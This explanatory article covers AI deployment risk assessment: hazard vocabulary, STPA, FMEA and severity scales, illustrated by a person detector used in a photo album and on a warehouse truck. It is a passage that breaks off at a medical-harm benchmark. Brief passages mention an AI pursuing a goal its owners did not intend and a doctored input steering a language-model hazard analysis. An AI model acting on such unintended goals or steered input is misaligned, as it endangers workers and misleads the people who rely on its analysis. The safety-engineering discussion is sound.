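# Judging the risk of an AI deployment: how the severity of harm depends on the application

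## What harm, hazard and risk mean

Assessing the risk of an AI deployment means estimating how badly a system could hurt people, or damage things they value, in one particular use, and how likely that is. Engineers assessed railways, chemical plants and aircraft this way long before anyone did it for AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The error rate of the model alone is one of several inputs, and often a poor guide to the risk.

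The number of errors a program makes is a poor guide to the harm it causes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a program for finding people in pictures misses one person in 1,000. A photo-album app runs it on pictures of 1,000,000 people a year. It misses 1,000 of them, which leaves some holiday photos out of search results but injures nobody. A warehouse uses the same program on a driverless truck, which encounters a worker 1,000 times a year and fails to detect the worker once. The truck makes far fewer errors than the app, but its one error can kill someone.

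### The vocabulary

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014) is the usual reference for the terms. The two main international standards bodies wrote this short guide, which engineers call Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. They confirmed it in July 2025, so its definitions are current.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (some AI frameworks add harm to rights and society) | A worker's broken leg, or death |
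| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving truck |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The truck drives on when it should brake |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | A worker stands in the truck's path |
| Risk | The probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm | The chance of an injury in a year, together with how bad it would be |
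| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society | The chance of such an injury that people accept in a warehouse |
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | The truck's risk is no higher than that |

The probability of harm in the definition of risk depends on how much people's work exposes them to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

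Under these definitions, a safe truck still carries some risk, but no more than people accept. How much risk they accept is a value judgement that testing the truck cannot settle. Because many readers take "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong, ISO/IEC advise writers to avoid the word as an adjective and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The advice also suits phrases like "a safe model", because a model such as the person detector cannot be called safe or unsafe until someone decides what it will control.

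Guide 51 leaves open how to combine probability with severity. The oldest answer is to multiply them. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary chapter on system safety, traces this to a paper of 1711 by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and defines risk as the expected value of harm. If an activity can end in several harmful outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and severities s₁, s₂ and so on, then

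Risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The sum lets engineers compare a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, but it makes a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people equal to one certain death, and most people would not rank the two equally. It also requires putting every harm on a single scale. To avoid both problems, the chapter allows a list instead of a number, with separate entries for deaths, disabilities, property and ruined ecosystems, and with extreme events described individually.

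### From a missed detection to an injury

Three more terms, error, fault and failure, describe the technical part of an accident. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes them from an international software vocabulary and warns that standards do not use them consistently. An error is a wrong state of the system, or a human action that produces a wrong result. A fault is the form an error takes in the software. A failure occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within its specified limits. If a team collects no training pictures of crouching people, that omission is an error, and the trained detector's inability to detect crouching people is the fault. In machine learning, "error" usually means a single wrong output, which this definition also covers.

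On the truck, the accident then runs like this:

1. Model error: the detector outputs "no person" for a camera frame with a worker in it.
2. System failure: the truck has to stop for people, and it drives on.
3. Hazardous situation: the worker is in the path of a truck that is not going to stop.
4. Harm: the worker does not get clear, and the truck breaks a leg or kills.

The application first matters between steps 1 and 2. The wrong output is the same in the album and on the truck, but the application determines whether that output controls a search index or a set of brakes. It also determines everything that follows: whether anything heavy is moving, whether people are near it, and how much time they have to get out of the way. In the album, the search does not return the picture, which is a failure of sorts at step 2, but the sequence ends there because there is no hazard. The sequence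 can also end early on the truck. If a separate laser scanner stops the truck for any obstacle, the detector's error never becomes a failure of the truck. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, draws the same kind of sequence with technical, human and social lines of defence along it, and defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm "caused by the use of AI", a definition that includes how the AI is used.

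Such a sequence is usually called a "chain of events", but *Definitions and Terminology* reasonably objects that the causes of an accident form a network. A necessary cause is one without which the accident would not have happened. By that test, the collision had three other necessary causes: a speed too high for a late stop, a worker on foot in that aisle, and a manager's decision to let people and trucks share it. An assessor who looks only at the detector will miss these three places to intervene.

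### Two rival usages

Company documents often use "risk" in a different sense. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. The standard covers risk "faced by organizations". For the warehouse owner, the truck's risk therefore includes late deliveries, a fine and a lawsuit, but also the chance that orders go out faster than planned. A worker's injury counts only to the extent that it sets back the owner's objectives.

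If an owner makes worker safety an objective, the two definitions become similar. ERA's *Risk*, a page on safety culture from the EU's railway agency, uses the ISO 31000 wording, and the agency cares about train crashes. But under Guide 51, an injury counts toward the risk whether or not the owner cares about it. Faster deliveries are not part of the risk, and people can consider them only later, when they decide how much risk to tolerate.

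This difference has already caused trouble for AI standards. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) group the definition of risk in the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, with Guide 51's. The slides also list the definition of risk among the points on which two international AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, differ from the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that managing those risks differs fundamentally from managing risks to individuals. A firm could, in principle, carefully document the risks to its own objectives and never estimate the chance that its truck breaks someone's leg. ISO now lists ISO 31000 for revision, so the wording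 may change.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, defines "hazard" more narrowly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it coincides with the worst conditions in the surroundings. She thinks a definition like Guide 51's is too broad to be useful, because almost every state of a system has the potential to do harm. On a strict reading of Guide 51, the moving truck is a hazard throughout its working day, and the worker is in a hazardous situation at all 1,000 meetings, including the 999 at which the truck stops. An aircraft in flight would also be a hazard, and an air traffic system can't be designed to keep planes on the ground. Leveson instead defines the hazard for air traffic control as two planes closer together than the minimum separation. For a mobile robot that was to service the Space Shuttle's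 heat tiles, the first hazard on her list is a robot base too close to objects or people, a description that applies almost word for word to the warehouse.

Under Leveson's definition, a hazard is something designers can prevent. The worst-case clause requires the analyst to imagine a worker who is wearing headphones and facing the other way, so the analyst cannot dismiss the hazard because people usually jump aside. A risk estimate under Guide 51 does take into account that people may jump aside. The two definitions work together well enough if engineers use Leveson's to find what they must prevent and Guide 51's to judge how much it matters.

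*Definitions and Terminology* objects that worst-case definitions of this kind would still count routine flight as a hazard, because a plane can run into a storm. In *STPA Handbook*, a manual for Leveson's method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) avoid this problem by also requiring that a hazard be a state the system should never be in, which excludes any state it needs for its ordinary work.

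Her definition also requires deciding where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the environment. The maker of the truck would put speed, brakes and sensors inside the boundary and the worker's alertness outside. The warehouse owner can draw it around the whole building, so that it also includes the layout of the aisles and the timing of shifts. A wider boundary includes more hazards and more ways to prevent them, including cheap ones such as a fence. A developer who draws the boundary around the model can assess only the miss rate, because everything that distinguishes the truck from the album lies outside.

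### Reliability and good intentions

Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson complained that engineers learn to equate this with safety. Her book gives a counterexample. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. When its legs unfolded, their sensors gave off spurious signals, as engineers knew such sensors did. The software treated these signals as a touchdown, following its requirements, and shut off the engines some 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

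Similarly, a detector can meet its requirement and the truck can still hit someone. If the specification allows one miss in 1,000, a missed worker within that rate is not a failure of the detector. Even a detector that never missed would not prevent a collision if it covered five metres and the truck needed six to stop. Conversely, a truck that halts at every shadow is unreliable as a carrier but unlikely to hurt anyone. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She argues against treating reliability figures as the measure of safety, but the miss rate still matters. With everything else on the truck unchanged, a detector with a tenth of the misses would cut the risk from misses to a tenth.

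In AI, safety can also be confused with alignment, which means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf objects that alignment is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do, whereas safety engineers also consider what harm follows when the system does exactly that. In Khlaaf's example, a driverless car is required to get into the proper lane for a turn. It could do so while forcing another driver to brake hard, so it also has a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, driving at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

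Alignment researchers can reply that humans value not getting hurt, and that many researchers took up alignment to prevent harm. Khlaaf grants that developers may specify alignment so as to prevent harm, but argues that risk assessment is still necessary because well-meant specifications produce hazards that nobody has explored. For example, even if the truck's software ranks never touching a person above every other goal, the truck will still run into a worker it has not detected.

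Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety, which is harder to accept. An AI system can drive a truck at a worker because it pursues a goal its owners did not intend, or because it fails to detect the worker. Work that removes the first cause lowers the risk, just as better brakes do. An assessor should list misalignment among the possible causes of a hazard, but should not take evidence of alignment as proof that the hazards are under control.

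### How AI writing mixes the terms up

Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, collected examples of these terms being misused. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. The International AI Safety Report, a review prepared for the 2025 Paris AI summit, cites a taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall and Kanayama's own definitions are not quite right either, at least by Guide 51. They call risks negative impacts that will occur and harms damage that has already occurred, but a risk may never lead to harm, and an injury is a harm whether it happened last year or will happen next year. Translation adds to the confusion because the French *risque* can also mean what English calls a hazard (Electropedia, *risk*, 2013).

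Repeating Microsoft's mistake of listing an inadequate fail-safe as a harm would seriously weaken a risk assessment. An inadequate fail-safe does not itself hurt anyone. On the truck, it is one reason a wrong output can lead to a collision, while the album has nothing for a fail-safe to prevent. An assessor who lists it as a harm cannot rate its severity, because that depends on what the fail-safe was meant to stop. Even if the assessor enters a rating, the broken leg has no row of its own, so nobody estimates how likely it is.

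Test names borrowed from other fields can also mislead. Khlaaf explains that in computer security, a red-teaming exercise stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model until it produces harmful text. A customer who knows the older meaning may wrongly assume that the developer has tested its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

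Careful writers also tend to place the hazard inside the model. Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model that generates text biased for or against certain groups, with a severity of "critical". Habli's is the misreading of a "slow down" sign in fog. By Leveson and Thomas's rules, both are causes rather than hazards. The hazard on the road is a car going too fast for what lies ahead, which can happen even if the car reads every sign correctly. The biased text is a harder case because Khlaaf's example names no application. The same text might appear in the draft of a novel or decide who gets a job interview, so rating its severity as "critical" is a guess until someone specifies the use.

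## Describing the use and finding its hazards

Before anyone can rate a system's risk, someone must write down what the system is for, where it will run and what its output triggers. The table gives this information for the photo album and the warehouse truck, which share a person detector. Its entries are illustrative, like the numbers in the example.

| To write down | Photo album | Warehouse truck |
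|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose: the use that the provider or deployer states | Finding people in a user's own photos | Carrying pallets along marked aisles and stopping for people on foot |
| Foreseeable misuse: a use nobody intended, but which ordinary behaviour makes likely | Searching stills from a security camera for an intruder | Sending the truck into the loading yard when the aisles are full |
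| Operating conditions | Any photo that a user uploads | Indoors, with the lights on, on a dry floor, below a set speed |
| Who is exposed | Users and the people in their photos | Workers on foot, who meet the truck 1,000 times a year, and the occasional visitor |
| What the output triggers | A search result | The brakes |
| What else stands between a wrong output and harm | The user can scroll through the photos | The worker may get clear |

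Misuse can make the rest of the description wrong. Missing a person in a search of holiday photos is a nuisance, but if someone uses the same tool to search security stills, the missed person may be a burglar whom the guard stops looking for. Exposure can also change over time. Workers who have watched the truck stop a hundred times may start walking out in front of it, and the figure of 1,000 meetings a year will then be too low.

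A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work properly. Safe driving on a motorway in clear weather is no evidence that a car will drive safely on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf thinks every AI system needs an ODD, and extends the idea into a procedure for finding hazards.

### Khlaaf's hazard table

Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories:

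- **Application or domain**, such as finance, law or human health. A model that people use in several domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use.
- **Users and agents.** These include the end user, but also the people whose data trained the model, the people it makes predictions about, and the workers who label its data. For a human in the loop, the assessor also has to state the role, which can range from adding friction to carrying accountability.
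- **Vector**, the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data, the source code or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics**, such as race, age or disability.
- **Assets**, such as data, computing power, staff and money.

The assessor first chooses an application and a level of detail, which may be the whole product, its architecture or a single piece of hardware. The assessor then looks for hazards that arise from combinations of the five categories. Each hazard gets a row in a table that lists its source, a description, the event that triggers it, an entry for each category and the potential effects. The row ends with a risk index that combines a severity category with a frequency, followed by the recommended mitigations and a second index for the risk that remains. The team repeats the process until it has removed every undesirable risk.

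One of Khlaaf's sample rows concerns a neural network that detects skin cancer in images. The source is the system's design, at the training stage. The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups of patients, and the trigger is using the classifier on skin that is not white. Under the five categories, Khlaaf enters human health, end user, training data, race, and data. The potential effect is a higher chance that the classifier labels a cancer benign or misses it. The index is 2B, which means "critical" and "probable". Khlaaf leaves the mitigations and the second index blank.

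The row shows when a flaw in the data matters, which an average accuracy score would hide, but it leaves out the harm that follows. A misclassification can injure someone only once somebody acts on it, and the entry "end user" does not identify who that is. The error does little harm if the user is a dermatologist who would have taken a biopsy anyway, but someone at home with a phone app may put off seeing a doctor for a year and die. Khlaaf's scale places death in a category above "critical", so 2B looks too low for the app. To rate the row, an assessor needs to know what the output triggers and what else could prevent harm, which the five categories address only indirectly. The categories also don't cover light, weather or speed, which ODDs for cars do cover. Khlaaf invites users to add categories, and the owner of the truck would have to add some for these conditions.

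The list of users and agents is the most useful part of the scheme, because it leads the assessor to consider people who would never be part of a test of the finished product. In another sample row, the person at risk is a worker who labels hateful material to train a model. The harm is lasting mental distress, which can happen before anyone deploys the model.

### Going part by part

A table gives an assessor somewhere to record hazards but little help in thinking of them. Safety engineers have methods for that, and one of the oldest is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through a system part by part. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team lists what each part has to do, how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood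 and detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

If dirt on the lens blinds the truck's camera, the failure might score 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 5 for detection, which multiply to 180. A smear on a phone's lens, with a severity of 1 and the same other scores, gets 20. The detection score has to rise as a failure gets harder to notice. Rismani and colleagues summarize it as rising when detection is more likely, which would push the most obvious failures up the list.

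Guideword methods, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), start from what a system should do and use a fixed set of words to prompt the team to imagine deviations. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), lists "none", "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late", "as well as", "part of", "opposite" and "other than". If a forklift's function is "brake for a person", then "none" means it drives on, "too late" means it brakes when the worker is already under the forks, and "as well as" means it also brakes for cardboard boxes. The IET adds prompts for AI parts, including inaccurate predictions and distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the data the model was trained on. It also suggests including a data scientist, who may know of failures that the rest of the team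 has never encountered.

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI because it was developed around hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, meaning that a flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because designers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf would still use FMEA for hardware parts, as part of a wider assessment.

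Leveson and Thomas make a more general objection that also applies to HAZOP. Studying parts or events separately and then combining the results works only if they act independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be studied two at a time. They argue that these conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical machines, but that software has made systems so complex that the approach no longer works as well. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers locked, a safeguard meant to prevent pilots from deploying them in the air. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up and hit an embankment.

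No single part had broken. An FMEA of the switches would have covered the effects of a switch failing, and a guideword study might well have covered the effects of the reversers not deploying. Neither method naturally leads analysts to consider what pilots do when they wrongly think the reversers have deployed.

Harm can also arise when separately designed products interact. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them. When the boats docked, nobody could drive the cars away, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

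### STPA on the truck

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a broken part. The following example applies its four steps to the truck, with invented details.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing. For the truck, the losses are L-1, a person dies or suffers an injury, and L-2, damage to the truck, the goods or the building. The hazards, in Leveson's sense of the word, are states of the whole system:

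- H-1: The truck comes closer to a person than the minimum distance (L-1).
- H-2: The truck comes too close to racks or other objects (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The load shifts or falls off (L-1, L-2).
- H-4: The truck blocks an escape route (L-1).

"The detector misses a worker" is not on the list because it names a component and is only one cause of H-1. The list is deliberately short because Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Anyone who thinks only about missed detections can easily overlook H-4, but a truck that stops for every shadow may stop in front of a fire exit. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. For H-1, the truck must keep the minimum distance, and if it ever gets closer, the system must detect this and prevent a collision.

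Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The warehouse manager sets routes and speed limits. The truck's software controls the motor and brakes within those settings. Feedback travels the other way. The camera and detector signal to the software whether the path is clear, and accident reports go to the manager.

The drawing alone can reveal missing feedback. In the example's illustrative figures, the worker gets clear nine out of ten times that the truck fails to detect them. Unless workers report these near misses, the manager won't know about them and may believe that the truck always detects people.

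**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the drawing and asks in what circumstances it would create a hazard. There are four ways, shown here for the command to brake:

| Way of going wrong | On the truck | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake when a worker is in the path | H-1 |
| Given | The software brakes hard while a tall load is going round a bend | H-3 |
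| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes when the truck no longer has room to stop | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes before the worker has left the path | H-1 |

The circumstances are essential because they determine whether braking is safe. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. The first row would therefore stay even if the truck had a laser scanner.

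**Causes.** Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action. Missing or late braking could have these causes, among others:

- The worker is crouching, and the detector outputs "no person".
- The detector outputs "person" for a single frame, and the software discards it as noise.
- The worker is behind a rack, and no sensor covers the corner.
- The manager has raised the speed limit to clear a backlog, and the truck now needs more room to stop than the detector covers.

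The analyst also looks for cases where the command is right but has no effect, such as when the wheels slide on a wet floor.

Only the case of the crouching worker counts towards the detector's illustrative miss rate of one in 1,000. In the other cases, the detector works correctly or the worker is never in its view, so a lower miss rate would not prevent the collision.

STPA produces no probabilities or scores, so it does not show the owner which of these causes to fix first. FMEA gives a rough ranking, so an owner may reasonably want to use both. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, they wrote the STPA manual, and some of their evidence comes from presentations at STPA workshops. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning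 parts, calls the method labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and uses language models to help. STPA's advantage in finding interactions is plausible, because STPA has analysts look for them and FMEA does not, but the claim of lower cost deserves some doubt.

### Trying the methods on AI

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They introduced FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and then discussed each for about ten minutes. They alternated the order of the two methods between interviews.

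The practitioners liked the structure that both methods offered. They noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and one researcher called it "very agnostic to the socio-technical context". Many liked STPA because it begins with the people affected and what they value, though an ethicist warned that boxes and arrows represent social life poorly. Several asked how either method could work on a model with no defined application. They also doubted that their employers were ready. A product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person, and a researcher described how hard it was to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system.

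The interviewees gave first impressions. None had training in safety engineering, and only two were engineers. The interviews are good evidence about obstacles inside companies, but they cannot show whether either method finds the hazards that matter.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the hazard analysis method STPA to three systems: a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to set insulin doses, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. Their sources ranged from a meeting and a published paper for the sepsis model to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image tools. They were able to use all four steps of STPA with some adjustments. They set the boundary of the analysis around the work of building and using a model, because developers said they had little control over what a model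 learns internally.

The hazards of the sepsis model depend on how a hospital deploys it. The model is meant to advise doctors, who make the decision. If a hospital requires doctors to act on its alarms, the model in effect makes the decision for them, and the same false alarm becomes a different hazard even though the software hasn't changed.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also propose a class of causes that they consider unique to AI, in which safeguards fail to keep up with retraining, updates or wider use. The point is sound but less new than they suggest, because the handbook by Leveson and Thomas already lists control rules that become inadequate as things change. One author carried out all three analyses and checked the results against the literature and with experts. This shows that STPA can be done on AI, but not whether a second analyst would find the same hazards.

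*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the STPA method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The steps of STPA map clearly onto the parts engineers built in an ordinary machine, but they need reinterpreting for a trained neural network, which has no such parts for its decisions.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model to perform hazard analysis. It treats the language model, the layer that checks its answers, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call as controllers. The problems it finds include a call to the model that nobody logs, a report emailed with errors unresolved, and a doctored description that steers the analysis. All of these arise in the software around the model, so testing only the model would miss them. They can cause harm indirectly, if the owner of a truck trusts an analysis that no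 longer includes the crouching worker.

### When the use changes

A hazard analysis holds only for the use it describes. A well-known example from outside AI is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course on 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after its launch sequence began, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

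One routine in that software aligned the unit before lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for some seconds into the flight, so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to alter software that worked. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than the earlier rockets. The routine converted a number that depended on this speed into a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767, and the number was too large. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

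The engineers had looked for this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it, protected four, and left three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a wide margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it. According to the board, a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. The board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operational restrictions, which is effectively an ODD.

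Moving the detector from the photo album to the truck can likewise change how often it errs, as well as what an error does. The example has so far used the same illustrative miss rate in both places, which is a generous assumption. People in holiday photos tend to stand upright and face the camera, while people in a warehouse bend down behind pallets, so a miss rate measured on the photos is a poor guide to the miss rate in the warehouse.

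Some of the difficulty that people blame on AI comes from the setting. Writing about driverless cars in *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that any system that works in the open world, with or without machine learning, will encounter situations its designers did not foresee. They recommend documenting every assumption about the setting and continuing to check it while the system is in service. For the truck, the assumptions would include a dry floor, the speed limit and about 1,000 meetings a year.

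An AI system may also change while its setting stays the same. The IET recommends rerunning automated tests against the original pass criteria whenever a model changes, and reviewing the risk regularly if the model keeps learning in service. These tests can catch a detector that has got worse, but they can't detect that a truck now works in the yard, because the criteria were written for the aisles. Someone has to compare the written description of the truck's use with what it is actually doing. If the two no longer match and the risk is higher than previously thought, Nolte and colleagues call for a new evaluation and, in severe cases, for grounding the whole fleet until engineers have dealt with the problem.

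## Rating how severe the harm could be

Once assessors have listed the hazards of a use, they rate how bad the harm from each could be. Engineers usually sort harms into four or five categories instead of giving each a number, because people can generally agree that a death is worse than a broken leg but not on how many times worse. The category affects how rare the failure has to be and how much protection the designers must build in.

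### Four scales

The US Department of Defense sets out its severity scale in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), and Khlaaf adapted that scale for language models. Carmakers use the classes in ISO 26262, which the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes in a study of lane-keeping systems. Makers of airliners use the categories in *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

| Military equipment (MIL-STD-882E) | Cars (ISO 26262) | Airliners (FAA) | Language models (Khlaaf) |
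|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more | **S3:** death, or life-threatening injuries that the person may not survive | **Catastrophic:** two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", significant loss of assets, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
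| **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | **S2:** severe or life-threatening injuries that the person will probably survive | **Hazardous:** serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | **Critical:** incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, or a consequential error for many people |
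| **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | **S1:** light and moderate injuries | **Major:** physical distress, possibly with injuries, or significantly more work for the crew | **Major:** an injury or consequential error for a few people |
| **Negligible:** an injury that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 | **S0:** no injuries | **Minor:** some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | **Minor:** an injury or error with no long-term harm |
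| | | **No safety effect:** inconvenience | |

Categories in the same row are not equally severe. One death is in the top category for military equipment, cars and language models, but the death of one airline passenger is only "hazardous". A scale for aircraft that carry hundreds of people needs to distinguish one death from the loss of everyone on board. Aviation's scale also covers situations that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a crew with too much to do.

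The military scale puts a $10 million loss in the same category as a death. That threshold is a convention, and the Department of Defense raised the scale's dollar values in the 2012 revision. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to the standard, dates the present issue to 27 September 2023, so anyone who needs the thresholds for a contract should check that issue. ISO also lists the current edition of the relevant part of the car standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), for revision.

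Khlaaf's scale is the only one of the four that mentions discrimination or manipulation. It is also the loosest, because "direct harm" of any size counts as catastrophic. Read literally, that would include a bruise, even though the two lowest categories also cover injuries.

### The worst outcome or the likely one

If the driverless warehouse truck hits someone, it may break their leg or kill them. An assessor can rate the hazard by its most likely outcome or by its worst credible outcome. The table shows both ratings for the four hazards from the truck's hazard analysis, using the military categories. The outcomes are illustrative.

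| Hazard | Most likely harm | Category | Worst credible harm | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: too close to a person | A broken leg and weeks off work | Marginal | A worker dies | Catastrophic |
| H-2: too close to racks | A dented rack | Negligible | A rack falls on a worker, who dies | Catastrophic |
| H-3: the load shifts or falls | Broken goods | Negligible | A pallet falls on a worker, who dies | Catastrophic |
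| H-4: the truck blocks an escape route | A few minutes' delay | Negligible | People die in a fire | Catastrophic |

Neither method works well alone. Rating hazards by their likely outcome leaves every possible death out of the assessment before anyone has estimated how probable it is. Rating them by their worst outcome puts all four in the same category, which doesn't help the owner decide what to fix first.

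The most likely outcome also depends on which event the assessor starts from. In the example's illustrative figures, nine in ten workers whom the detector misses get clear of the truck, so the most likely outcome of a miss is no harm. The broken leg is the most likely outcome only once the truck has hit someone.

Under the military wording, a hazard is catastrophic if it "could result in" death, so it tends to be rated by its worst outcome. For cars, NHTSA reproduces an example method from ISO 26262 that lies between the two. It uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). A hazard is S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury is above 10%, and S2 if the chance of grade 3 or worse is above 10%. In the truck example, one collision in 20 (5%) is fatal, so the hazard is S3 only if enough other collisions cause grade 5 injuries, even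 though the plain description of S3 includes "fatal injuries".

A better solution is to give each outcome its own row. Of 20 collisions involving the truck, 19 injure someone and one kills someone. The assessor can rate the injuries as marginal and the death as catastrophic, and estimate a likelihood for each. If there is room for only one row, it is safer to use the worst credible outcome, as long as the assessor estimates the likelihood of that specific outcome. Combining "death" with the frequency of all collisions would overstate the number of deaths twentyfold.

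Assessors also have to judge which outcomes are credible. The photo album could contribute to a death if rescuers search it for the last picture of a missing hiker and the detector fails to find it, but few assessors would rate the album as catastrophic on that basis. They should not, however, exclude an outcome merely because it requires someone to break the rules. For example, NHTSA's analysts considered cars that steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Because there had been several reports of drivers not doing so, the analysts also rated each hazard with an inattentive driver. They considered 48 driving situations and kept the worst grade for each hazard.

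### The same error in different uses

When the detector misses a person, the harm can fall into almost any severity category, depending on the application. In the photo album, the harm is negligible at most. If a guard uses the same detector to search security stills and it misses a burglar who takes $200,000 worth of goods, the harm is marginal. On the truck, the worst credible harm is catastrophic.

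Aviation has long judged the severity of a failure by what the equipment is used for. The FAA expects passenger entertainment systems to have "no safety effect" when they fail, and mainly asks their makers to show that they cannot disturb the aircraft's other systems or hurt anyone, for example by starting a fire. A frozen seat-back display is an inconvenience, but if the same display froze in front of the pilots during a landing, the assessor would have to consider what information the pilots had lost.

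### What accuracy scores leave out

An accuracy score usually gives every error the same weight, so a model that fails to suggest a routine check-up can score the same as one that recommends a dangerous drug. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of medical advice that rates the harm from each error. The test uses 100 cases based on real ones at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sent a specialist a question about a patient. It covers 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic.

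Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means taking it could cause severe harm, and scores near the middle mean the action is debatable. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

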